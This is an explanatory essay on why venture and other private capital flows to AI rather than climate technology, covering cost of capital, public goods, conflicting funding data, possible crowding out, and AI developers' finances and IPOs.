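# Why private capital flows toward AI rather than climate technology, and why public goods struggle to raise money

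## What do investors buy, and what is a public good?

Private capital is money that people, funds and companies invest to get more back. In 2025 and 2026, venture investors put far more of it into artificial intelligence than into climate technology, which includes technologies that cut or remove greenhouse gas emissions or help people adapt to warming. A project that offers its funders no profit, such as a large AI model built for safety and then given away, cannot raise comparable sums. These differences arise partly because of what investors buy and partly because some very valuable things earn almost nothing for the people who make them.

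### A claim on future money

A company that needs cash can sell equity, which is a share of its ownership. Suppose an investor pays $2 million for a fifth of a young company. Once lenders have been paid, the investor is entitled to a fifth of any profits the company pays out, or a fifth of the price if someone buys the whole company. The company doesn't promise when it will pay or how much, and if it fails, the investor usually gets nothing.

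So the investor has to guess, and usually expresses the guess as an expected return, which is the average gain with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A $100 stake with equal chances of paying $300 or nothing has an average payoff of $150, which is an expected return of 50%. No single bet returns 50%, but that is about the average return for someone who makes many such bets, as professional investors do.

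The cost of capital is the minimum yearly return investors demand before they will fund a project of a given risk. In *Data Update 5 for 2026*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) describes it as an opportunity cost, the return investors could earn in the market on investments of equivalent risk. Investors need a larger payout when they have to wait, because money locked up for ten years misses ten years of compounding returns elsewhere. They also need a larger payout when a project is riskier, because most people would rather have a sure $150 than the coin toss, and will take the toss only if it pays more on average.

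In standard finance theory, however, only market-wide risk should raise the cost of capital. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies is barely affected when one of them loses a lawsuit, because good and bad luck at individual companies averages out, but a recession hits all hundred at once. Analysts measure market-wide risk with "beta", which tracks how strongly a share moves with the market as a whole (1 is average). NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026), a dataset that Damodaran compiles, shows that shares in US renewable energy companies swing more widely than shares in software companies, with a standard deviation of 65% against 57%. Yet the estimated return that shareholders require is lower for renewables, at 7.8% against 9.6%, because software shares move more strongly with the market. Software has a beta of 1.28, compared with 0.86 for renewables. The renewable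 group has only 15 firms, so the exact numbers may be imprecise.

### What a risky venture must promise

These pieces fit into one formula:

required payoff on success = investment × (1 + cost of capital)^years ÷ probability of success

The multiplication gives the amount the investment must return on average. The division accounts for failures, which pay nothing, so the successes must earn enough to cover them.

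An investor who puts $10 billion into a venture for ten years and demands 20% a year needs about $62 billion back on average, because ten years of growth at 20% multiplies money by about 6.2. If the venture has only a 10% chance of succeeding and returns nothing if it fails, success has to pay ten times that, about $620 billion. If a project is nearly certain to work and its investors ask for 8% a year, the same $10 billion has to return only about $22 billion after ten years.

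The $620 billion is what the investor's stake must be worth. If $10 billion bought a fifth of the company, and no later investor diluted that fifth, the whole company would have to reach about $3.1 trillion. If failure still returned half the original stake, the required payoff on success would fall only to about $574 billion. Delay has a much larger effect. Waiting twenty years instead of ten, at the same 20% annual return and the same odds, would raise the required payoff to about $3.8 trillion.

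A 20% rate is very high by stock market standards. Damodaran estimates that 80% of listed US companies have rates between 5.26% and 9.88%, and he would start with 11.66% for a small, newly listed AI company with global operations. At 11.66%, the same ten-year, one-in-ten venture would need to pay about $300 billion, half as much as at 20%. A company's youth alone doesn't seem to justify a large premium either, since Damodaran found no clear pattern in the returns shareholders require when he sorted listed firms by age.

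Venture investors do require higher returns than stock market investors. Part of the reason is that they hold fewer investments and cannot easily sell them, but much of the gap arises because their target rates include the chance of outright failure. Damodaran, in *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-up Firms*, lists typical targets of 50 to 70% a year for start-ups, falling to 25 to 35% for companies close to a stock market listing. He prefers to estimate the chance of failure separately, as the formula above does. The two methods can give the same result. An investor who wants an average of 20% a year from a venture with a one-in-ten chance of success over ten years needs about 51% a year if it succeeds, which is within his range for start-ups. Using both corrections together would count the risk of failure twice. An investor who put 51% into the formula and then divided by the 10% chance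 would require more than $6 trillion from the venture.

Venture investors have earned more modest returns. Damodaran, in *Activist Growth Investing*, reports that venture funds earned 17.93% a year over 1999–2018 and 13.80% over 2009–2018, when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, returned 15.92%. The end of the dot-com boom also raises the longer average; over 2001–2015, venture funds earned 4.2% a year. A rate of 20% is therefore best read as a demanding investor's requirement, a little above what the industry as a whole has earned even over a favorable period.

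The 8% case is, if anything, favorable to the investor. NYU Stern puts the cost of capital at 6.04% for listed renewable energy companies and 5.01% for power companies, against 9.34% for most software and 10.55% for semiconductors. A lower cost of capital makes a project easier to fund, so clean electricity has an advantage over AI on this measure, but it still needs a payoff large enough to cover that lower cost.

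### Whose money it is

"Investors" covers several groups of people with different obligations, and a project that one group would refuse may suit another perfectly well.

Venture capital is equity investment in young, risky companies. The partners of a venture fund choose the companies, but most of the money comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. The fund normally has to pay these backers out in about ten years, and the partners keep a share of the profits, often a fifth. They therefore look for companies that somebody will want to buy at a very high price within the decade, because the gains from a few companies have to cover the losses on many others.

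Venture partners, including those who feel strongly about the climate, mostly invest other people's retirement savings, and the people who manage those savings have duties of their own. In the United States, the pension provisions in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* require those who run a private employer's pension plan to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", to invest with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters, and normally to diversify to limit the risk of large losses. Trustees can invest in a battery maker if they think it is a good investment for the retirees, but they have little room to accept a worse investment just because the batteries would help everyone else.

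Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres or power plants. Executives propose it, the board approves the large items, and both answer to shareholders. The money comes from the company's profits or borrowing. A big established firm can wait longer than a venture fund because it has no ten-year deadline and may profit from a new asset in ways a stand-alone start-up could not. For example, a data centre may be worth building partly because it keeps existing customers from leaving.

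Lenders, by contrast, receive only interest and their money back, however well the borrower does, so they care mainly about what could go wrong. On a one-year loan at 6.02%, NYU Stern's figure for what renewable energy companies pay to borrow, the lender makes nothing on average if the chance of losing the whole sum reaches about 5.7%. Lenders therefore won't fund a venture with a one-in-ten chance of success, however much it might eventually be worth. In project finance, banks and other lenders fund a single asset, such as a wind farm, through a company that owns nothing else, and rely on the income from its electricity for repayment. Bankers and bond managers make these decisions, and answer to depositors, clients and their own shareholders.

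Debt lowers the cost of capital because it is cheaper than equity. Listed renewable energy companies get 53% of their capital from debt, compared with 5% for software companies. The renewable companies' shareholders require a 7.77% return and their debt costs 4.51% after tax, which average to the 6.04% above when weighted by their shares of capital. Companies cannot borrow on those terms for a new technology without a record of steady income, so they have to rely on more expensive equity until it has one.

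Philanthropic donors don't expect their money back. They decide for themselves what to fund, while a foundation's trustees owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. Government money comes from taxes and public borrowing. It is allocated by legislators and agencies, who answer to voters. Only governments can also make people pay. Adam Smith thought this gave the state the job of providing works that are useful to society as a whole but whose "profit could not repay the expense to any individual" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*).

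### The streetlight problem

Smith's description comes close to what economists now call a public good, which is something that nobody can be stopped from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The encyclopedia's example is a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and he has no less light when she does.

In an invented example, a street lamp costs $1,500, and each of twenty households on the street would value its light at $100. Together they would gain $2,000, so the lamp is worth having. No household will buy it alone, since that means paying $1,500 for $100 of benefit. Each can also hope to free ride, which means enjoying the light while the others pay for it.

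Suppose a company puts up the lamp anyway, asks for contributions door to door, and collects $300. The other $1,700 of benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. The company's private return, what it earns for itself, is a loss of $1,200, while the social return, which counts everyone's gains and costs, is a gain of $500. Appropriability is the share of a product's value that its maker can collect as revenue, in this case 15%. Externalities can also be harmful. The price of coal power leaves out the damage from the plant's smoke and carbon dioxide unless a law adds it.

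Whether something is a public good depends on technology and law as well as its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that radio broadcasts used to be public goods because stations could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology made it easier to exclude listeners. Whether an AI model is a public good depends on how its developer releases it. A company that sells access by subscription can exclude people who do not pay. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without paying the company.

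It is generally hard to stop others from using a new idea, and the return to society can be much larger than the return to the investor. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the social return for the whole US economy by dividing the present value of the growth that research brings by the cost of the research. The United States spends about 2.7% of its income on research and development each year, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If the spending causes the growth, each year's research permanently raises income by 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 36% of a year's income today, or about 13 times what the research cost. Jones and Summers summarize the return as more than $10 of benefit for each dollar spent.

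That baseline depends heavily on the assumption that formal research causes all the growth. Jones and Summers also adjust for slow adoption, the machinery that new ideas need and progress from other sources, which all lower the estimate, and for health gains and benefits abroad, which raise it. The return still looks high to them after these changes. However, it is an average and a poor guide to the return on any one project. Some research may even earn its owners more than it is worth to society, for instance when a new product mainly takes customers from an old one.

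The economist Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, studied the years 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators kept very little of the benefit from their innovations, while most of it went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives his estimate of the innovators' share as about 2.2% of the total. This figure covers the whole economy, including software and computers, so the small share innovators keep cannot by itself explain why investors prefer one field to another. Investors care about how much money a venture can collect, which may be a large amount even if it is a small share of the total benefit.

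Climate technology can provide both ordinary products and public goods. A solar farm sells electricity, which is an ordinary product because the supplier can cut off customers who do not pay, and a kilowatt-hour used by one household cannot be used by another. The farm may also displace coal or gas and so avoid some warming. The avoided warming is a global public good, and it benefits even people who never buy the farm's power. Unless a government or a willing buyer pays for the avoided emissions, the owners earn money only from the electricity. A plant that removes carbon dioxide from the air and buries it has no electricity to sell, and almost everything it produces is a public good.

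## How much money goes to AI and to climate technology, and does one take from the other?

AI companies raise many times as much venture capital as climate companies do. But clean energy is well ahead of AI in total investment, which also includes power plants, grids, data centres and electric cars. So whether money goes to AI "instead of" climate technology depends partly on whether we count venture capital or total investment. Even AI's lead in venture capital doesn't mean that climate companies would otherwise have had the money.

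### Venture capital

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted $427.1 billion of venture capital worldwide in 2025. AI firms received $258.7 billion of it, or 61%, up from 30% in 2022. The data company CB Insights, cited in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), counted $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as much as in the same months of 2025. AI funding grew 2.8-fold between those periods, and its share rose from about half to 71%.

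AI's share of venture capital is even larger in the United States. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2026), put it at 65.4% in 2025, and *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) puts it at 82.7% for the first nine months of 2026. The table adds two other global totals from the data companies PitchBook (reported in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook*, 2026) and Crunchbase (reported in Huxiu's *资本即产能*, 2026).

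| Who counted | Where and when | All venture capital | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | World, 2025 | $427.1 billion | 61% |
| PitchBook | World, 2025 | $512 billion | More than half |
| CB Insights | World, January–September 2026 | $698.3 billion | 71% |
| Crunchbase | World, January–September 2026 | $679 billion | – |
| PitchBook and NVCA | United States, 2025 | $320 billion | 65.4% |
| PitchBook and NVCA | United States, January–September 2026 | $515.8 billion | 82.7% |

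A few companies account for much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic took about a third of the world's venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, by CB Insights' count, and in the first quarter five deals made up 73% of the American total. Rounds of $100 million or more brought in 87.5% of the money American start-ups raised in the first half of the year, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), compared with about 56% in 2024. The headline amounts can overstate how much new money has arrived, because some large rounds include money that investors had already promised.

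Most start-ups have gained little from the boom. The median deal in CB Insights' data was $3.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, up from $3 million in 2025, and the number of deals fell 18% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, and together they took about a third of all funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

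Climate technology raises far less money than AI. The International Energy Agency's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) puts venture capital for energy start-ups at $27 billion in 2025, 10% less than the year before and the lowest total since 2020. Funding improved in 2026. Sustainability Online's *Climate tech funding stood at $19.6 billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that companies raised $19.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the research firm Net Zero Insights, which counts climate technology more broadly. Equity made up $15.8 billion of that, about 26% more than a year earlier. As in AI, the money went to fewer companies, with 686 deals in the quarter, the fewest since 2021.

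### Why the trackers disagree

The IEA reports a much smaller share of 2025 venture capital going to AI than the OECD does. It puts the share at "almost 30%" in its summary and one-third in its chapter on venture capital. Its figures are lower mostly because it defines AI companies more narrowly. It counts companies that develop general AI models, or the chips, infrastructure and security systems that go with them, but not companies that apply AI in other industries. For example, it classes KoBold Metals, which uses AI to search for mineral deposits, as a critical minerals company, though the company could reasonably count as AI under a broader definition.

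Climate totals vary for similar reasons. The IEA's $27 billion covers only energy start-ups that are developing their own technology, so it excludes a company that raises money to install other firms' solar panels. Sightline Climate, a research firm now called Currence, found that venture and growth investment in clean energy start-ups reached a three-year high in 2025, while the IEA recorded a third consecutive fall that year. Differences in scope probably explain much of this disagreement, but they also mean that people can cite reputable figures to claim either that climate funding is collapsing or that it is recovering.

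Trackers also disagree about what counts as venture capital. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion worldwide and CB Insights counted $187.2 billion. The accountancy firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The gap between the highest and lowest totals is about $28 billion, which is more than Net Zero Insights found for all climate technology in the quarter. Crunchbase and CB Insights counted nearly the same amount for AI, $102 billion and $103 billion, so nearly all of the difference between their totals comes from other deals. For example, CB Insights' list of Europe's largest deals that quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club, which most people would not consider a start-up.

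Even a single organization's figures can be inconsistent. The NVCA reports that AI received 65.4% of its 2025 total, but its dollar figures, $222 billion out of $320 billion, give 69%.

Dividing one tracker's AI figure by another's climate figure is therefore risky. In the IEA's dataset, which covers both fields, energy start-ups received almost 7% of all venture capital in 2025, down from an average of 10% over the previous three years. AI, narrowly defined, raised four to five times as much as energy in 2025. The gap would be wider if the AI category included companies that apply the technology in other fields.

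### Total investment

Venture capital is a small part of what the world spends on either field. The IEA expects investment in clean energy to reach $2.2 trillion in 2026. Capital expenditure by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by about 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Clean energy investment would still be about three times as large.

The comparison is rough. The AI figure includes things the five companies build that have little to do with AI, and it leaves out data centres built by other firms. The clean energy total includes electricity grids, nuclear power and energy efficiency as well as wind and solar farms. Clean energy would probably still come out ahead after any reasonable correction to either figure, though AI is catching up quickly.

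Most people who spend money on clean energy are not choosing between it and AI. A family that buys an electric car, for example, wouldn't otherwise have put the money into an AI lab. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted $59 billion of American investment in clean energy and transport in the third quarter. Purchases by households and businesses, mainly of electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels, made up 48%. Large clean power and industrial projects made up 41%, and factories 12%.

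Utilities can often recover the cost of a power line or a solar farm through customers' bills, at prices that regulators approve. In China and many other countries, state-owned companies build much of the electricity system and follow government plans as well as expected profits. Project developers do depend on private investors, but they can offer those investors steady income from equipment with a long record. Solar farms and other renewable projects with their own batteries drew record investment in the first half of 2026, according to Canary Media's *Solar-plus-storage is having a global growth spurt*.

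The shortage of money therefore mainly affects climate technologies that work in a laboratory or pilot plant but are not yet commercially proven, rather than the whole field. Most money for energy innovation comes from companies and governments. The IEA estimates that governments spent $55 billion on energy research and development in 2025 and that companies spent $160 billion in 2024, compared with the $27 billion from venture investors. But a company's research budget normally pays for its own projects, and a government grant seldom covers the whole cost of turning a prototype into a business. An independent start-up usually needs venture capital at that stage, and AI could plausibly make that capital harder to raise.

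### The case that AI takes money from climate start-ups

The IEA thinks that AI has drawn some venture capital away from energy because most venture funds look for high returns and are not committed to any particular kind of product. When they came to expect enormous gains from AI, they put more of their money there. A partner with money left for only one investment may have to choose between a battery company and an AI company.

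The agency also looked at the 50 largest funds that invest in energy, which supplied between 20% and 30% of energy venture capital from 2020 to 2025. Their move towards energy slowed after 2022 as their AI investments grew, and by 2025 each was investing an average of $400 million a year in AI. Smaller funds were less likely to switch to AI, or did so only in 2025, perhaps because more of them have a mandate to invest in a particular field.

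Funds that specialize in climate are on track to raise less than $1 billion from their backers in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021, according to PitchBook figures in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (Rozmaryn, 2026). This money goes to the funds before it reaches companies, so the drop may take several years to affect start-ups. *Washington climate tech founders score funding as AI boom drains investor cash* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that philanthropists in Washington state have already stepped in to support six young climate companies while investors favour data centres.

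AI isn't the only reason these specialist funds are struggling. American venture funds of all kinds raised just $67 billion in 2025, the least in nine years, and the number of first-time funds was 78% lower than in 2021. The NVCA blames a shortage of exits, meaning sales of start-ups or stock market listings. Until a fund sells its companies, its backers don't get their money back and have less to put into the next fund. A pension fund in that position might well drop a small climate fund and keep its place in a large, established one. Still, the fall of more than 90% at climate-specialist funds is steeper than one would expect from the industry's general troubles.

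AI may be taking people as well as money from climate technology. CTVC's *Inside the frenzied heart of the $11 trillion AI buildout* (2026), a report from an industry conference, begins with the quote "Me and all my climate friends are working on data centers now." Many of the data-centre developers at the conference had previously developed renewable energy. Engineers who can connect large projects to the grid are valuable to both industries. If AI firms pay them more, climate companies could face higher labour costs even when their own funding has held up.

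### Has the rest of the market shrunk?

Funding for US companies outside AI has not fallen as AI funding has grown, which suggests that AI has not mainly taken money from other fields. The NVCA and PitchBook figures imply that companies outside AI raised about $106 billion in 2024, between $98 billion and $111 billion in 2025, and about $89 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of nearly $120 billion a year. AI companies raised about $110 billion in all of 2024 and about $427 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

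Most of the AI money therefore seems to have been added to the venture market rather than taken from other start-ups. Much of it comes from technology companies and government investment funds. The NVCA also estimates that about 30% of AI capital is circular, meaning that a cloud computing company invests in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on that company's computing services. These deals bring the cloud company sales, which it would not get by paying for a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

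This doesn't rule out displacement. Venture capital was recovering from a slump, and without AI the rest of the market might have grown instead of staying roughly level. Even with a stable total, climate companies could have lost funding to others, such as defence start-ups, whose funding has risen.

The IEA's figures imply a total venture market of about $390 billion in 2025. If energy had kept the 10% share it averaged in the previous three years, it would have raised about $39 billion instead of $27 billion. Blaming AI for the whole $12 billion difference assumes that investors would have invested just as much in total without an AI boom. That is very unlikely, so I would treat $12 billion as a rough and generous estimate of how much AI took from energy.

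Electric vehicles explain more of the fall. Venture investment in electric vehicles and their batteries dropped from $22 billion to $5 billion in the four years after 2021. By then large manufacturers were selling millions of electric cars a year, and new firms struggled to enter the market. Five electric vehicle makers that had raised more than $6.5 billion between them have gone out of business since 2022. Outside this area, energy venture capital has been roughly flat since 2021.

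AI's role is therefore smaller, though perhaps still important. Total venture capital was 30% higher in 2025 than in 2023, but energy companies didn't share in the recovery. Competition from AI is a better explanation for why they missed it than for the original decline in their funding, which began while the whole venture market was shrinking.

### Data centres as customers for clean power

AI also brings money to some climate companies, because data centres need a lot of electricity at all hours. The owners of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, shut down its Unit 1 reactor in 2019 because it couldn't make enough money, although it still worked. Five years later, as Rozmaryn points out, the same reactor gained a new customer when Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years. The owner is now preparing to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

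A long contract of this kind makes a project much easier to finance, because a rich customer's promise to pay for 20 years removes one of the lenders' largest risks. It can also help new technology. Fervo Energy, which drills for underground heat to generate electricity, raised $2.2 billion when it listed its shares in May 2026, and then signed a new power deal with Google. X-Energy, which designs small nuclear reactors, has also gone public. In Heatmap's *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026), the venture investor Gabriel Kra was asked whether such listings owed more to big cloud companies' need for power than to broad enthusiasm for clean technology. He replied that those companies were driving the largest change in electricity demand in about a century.

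Climate venture funding was up 55% in the first half of 2026, and McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding*, credits data-centre construction with reviving some start-ups that had been at risk. In the third quarter, companies working on firm power, which is available in any weather, raised about $6.3 billion, according to Net Zero Insights. That was nearly a third of all climate funding, and it came from only 17 rounds. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the reactor developer Valar Atomics and the home battery company Base Power raised $1 billion each.

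Generalist investors supply a good deal of this money. Dawn Lippert of the venture firm Earthshot Ventures says 90% of the companies it backs also have general technology investors. That helps explain how climate companies can raise more while climate funds raise less. It may also make the companies' funding less dependable, since investors who came for the data-centre boom have little reason to stay if it ends.

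Companies with nothing to sell to data centres have less to gain from AI. American investment in carbon management projects, which capture, move or store carbon dioxide, was about $90 million in the third quarter of 2026, 6% less than a year earlier. Investment in clean fuels fell by 59% and in sustainable aviation fuel by 26%. But investment in hydrogen rose by 24% and in cleaner cement by 86%, although neither depends mainly on data centres, so the figures only partly fit the idea that AI has split climate technology into winners and losers. The amounts are also small enough that one large project can change the trend.

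The benefit to the climate is less certain than the benefit to climate companies. A reactor that restarts to supply a new data centre meets new demand, so it may prevent emissions from rising without reducing them. Many developers also want power sooner than a new reactor or geothermal plant can provide, and gas turbine manufacturers have seen a surge in orders. A gas plant built to supply a data centre could run for decades. AI companies will pay extra for electricity that is reliable and available soon, and some will pay extra for clean electricity, but speed and reliability often matter more.

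### Interest rates and subsidies

Energy venture capital began to fall after 2022, and the IEA names higher interest rates and an uncertain economy as the leading causes at first. Higher rates raise the cost of capital, which makes distant profits worth less. For example, $100 million due in ten years is worth about $56 million today at a cost of capital of 6%, and about $46 million at 8%. The pattern within energy fits this explanation quite well, as early funding for testing and prototypes has fallen by 20% since 2022, while the larger sums that companies need to grow have fallen by 40%.

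Interest rates were still a problem in 2026. The US Federal Reserve raised them in the third quarter, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site. The value of American private equity deals, in which funds mostly buy established companies, fell by 14.1% that quarter amid talk of further rate increases (Garfinkle, 2026, *U.S. private equity deal value was down 14.1% in Q3, PitchBook says*).

But higher interest rates should hurt AI too, because many AI companies also promise large profits in the distant future. The rates have hurt some of the firms that borrow to build data centres. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest, yield 15%, whereas its business needs rates closer to 6%, according to an analysis that Dominguez cites. The largest AI companies still raised record sums, presumably because investors' expectations of profit rose by more than the companies' cost of capital. Interest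 rates can therefore explain the difficulties of climate start-ups but not the success of the largest AI companies in raising money.

Government policy has a clearer effect, at least in the United States. Clean investment there was 22%, or nearly $17 billion, lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lower sales of electric and other zero-emission vehicles account for about $12 billion of the fall. Those sales set a record in the third quarter of 2025 because people rushed to buy before a federal tax credit expired that quarter, and they were 42% lower a year later. About three-quarters of the fall in investment therefore came from the loss of a subsidy and the comparison with an unusual quarter, and had little to do with investors choosing AI.

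Wind investment fell by 40% over the same year. Developers had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 to keep a generous version of another tax credit, and projects that start later must be producing power by the end of 2027. Investment in large solar and storage projects grew by 3% under the same deadline, so tax rules can't fully explain the fall in wind investment. They may still matter a great deal to investors in newer technologies, who have to guess what subsidies will exist in five or ten years, when a product is ready to sell.

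### How to tell the causes apart

Annual totals can't show how much AI funding, interest rates and subsidies each contributed to the fall in climate technology investment, because all three changed within a few years. Records of individual funds would be more useful. If AI is drawing money away, funds that are free to invest in AI should have cut their energy investments by more after the AI boom began than funds with a mandate to stay in energy, even for the same technology at the same stage. The IEA's comparison of large and small funds comes close to this test, and its result points towards displacement. But large funds also make more of the big, late investments that high interest rates discourage most, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

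Separate data on technologies that data centres don't buy would help. A study that combined carbon removal with nuclear power might find that AI had no effect on investment, even if AI had reduced funding for carbon removal and increased it for nuclear power.

Comparing countries is another way to test whether AI takes money from climate technology. American firms received about 75% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, yet American energy start-ups also increased their share of the world's energy venture capital that year, to about half. If competition from AI were the main problem, one would expect them to have suffered most. Nuclear companies, several of which hope to supply data centres, accounted for much of the increase. European start-ups' share of energy venture capital also rose, from 15% to 25% in five years, in a region that receives far less AI money. The American figures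 suggest that AI's demand for power has at least partly made up for its competition for capital, while the European figures are compatible with AI drawing some money away from energy. Neither comparison accounts for differences in subsidies or for the decline in electric vehicle funding, which affected some countries more than others.

A sharp fall in AI investment would be a better test. If AI has been crowding out climate technology, generalist funds should return to areas such as carbon removal and clean fuels, provided that interest rates and subsidies stay about the same. If AI matters mainly as a customer for climate technology, the companies that planned to sell power to data centres would lose both their buyers and investors, and total climate funding could fall along with AI funding.

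## What returns do investors expect from AI companies?

Many investors in AI companies hope to multiply their money many times over, and they accept a real chance of losing it. Some have already done very well, at least on paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, five years after its founding. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price makes sense only if Anthropic's profits grow enormously. Venture funds probably would not have invested in a company with modest, reliable profits, because of how those funds make their money.

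### Why venture funds need enormous wins

Venture funds count on a few winners to cover many losses. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests its clients' money in venture funds, reviewed about 7,000 investments that such funds made between 1985 and 2014. About half returned less than they cost. Around 6% returned at least ten times their cost, and these produced roughly 60% of all the money returned. The data cover only funds that Horsley Bridge had picked, so the percentages may differ for the industry as a whole.

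University endowments, which supply some of the money, have had similar results. Those with more than $5 billion earned 7.8% a year over the three years to June 2025, while the S&P 500 returned 19.7% a year, according to 金融界's *美国大型大学捐赠基金跑赢标普500指数* (2026). Private investments lowered the endowments' returns. A year later, several expected to match or beat the index, and Margaret Chen of the consultancy Cambridge Associates credited a handful of very successful private companies. Harvard's endowment held about $2.2 billion of shares in one of them, the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.

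In a hypothetical example, a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies and wants to earn 15% a year for ten years, before fees. It needs about $405 million back. Six companies fail, two return what the fund put in, and one triples the fund's money. The tenth has to return $355 million, more than 35 times the fund's investment in it. The table compares this with a case in which the tenth company is a safe business that earns 8% a year.

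| Companies | With one enormous win | With a safe company instead |
|---|---|---|
| Six that fail | $0 | $0 |
| Two that return the stake | $20 million | $20 million |
| One that triples it | $30 million | $30 million |
| The tenth company | $355 million | $22 million |
| Total from $100 million | $405 million | $72 million |
| Yearly return | 15% | about –3% |

The safe company more than doubles the fund's $10 million investment, but the fund still loses over a quarter of its total capital. A portfolio of ten safe companies would earn 8% a year, and the fund's backers could hope for that much from ordinary shares, which they can sell at any time. The partners can't tell in advance which company will be the big winner, so they want each one to have some chance of returning 35 times their investment. They may turn down a company that will very probably double their money but has no chance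 of doing much better.

A larger fund needs its winning companies to be worth more. If the fund in the example owns a tenth of the winning company when it sells its stake, that company has to be worth about $3.6 billion. A fund fifty times as big, with the same pattern of results, needs a company worth almost $180 billion, and very few industries produce companies of that size.

### What makes AI companies attractive

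AI developers can hope to sell to almost any organisation whose staff work at computers, so the possible payoff is large enough for even the biggest funds. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Customers also tend to increase their spending over time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

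This growth is unusually fast. Anthropic's annual run rate rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, an analysis for PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). A run rate scales up recent sales to a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds the revenue actually earned. Salesforce, one of the largest sellers of business software, took about 24 years to reach $30 billion a year. Fast growth also shortens investors' wait for a return. An investor who demands 20% a year needs 2.5 times the original stake after five years, compared with 6.2 times after ten.

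A developer can also train a model once and sell it to any number of customers, as a software company does with a program. As sales grow, each customer covers less of the cost of training. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Tully calculates that it took in $2.08 for every dollar by the second quarter of 2026.

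Investors can pay in stages and stop after bad news. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million, has one chance in five of working, and would be worth $400 million to its investors if it did. Paying the full amount at the start would lose $20 million on average, because the average payoff is only $80 million. But if a $10 million prototype shows whether the idea works, the investors pay the other $90 million only one time in five. Their average cost falls to $28 million, and they gain $52 million on average.

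The largest labs have partly given up this advantage. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, so it has to pay whether or not it needs the capacity.

AI companies have also given their backers ways to cash out well within a fund's ten-year life. In late 2024 the Japanese investment company SoftBank offered to buy up to $10 million of shares from each eligible employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI was private then and still is. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), raising about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. The shares closed 17% higher even though American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close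 17% above IPO price*). Early investors usually have to wait several months after an IPO before they can sell, but they then have a market large enough to sell in.

### Computing costs and rivals

AI differs from software in the cost of serving customers. A software company can supply one more copy of a word processor for almost nothing, but an AI model needs computing power every time someone uses it. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

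Its finances then improved a great deal, though not steadily. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding the donation charges and employees' share awards, its profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter.

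Competitors can also catch up quickly. Rolfes estimates that a lead on standard tests of AI ability has a half-life of six to twelve months, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep narrowing the gap. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to an impressive rival model from OpenAI.

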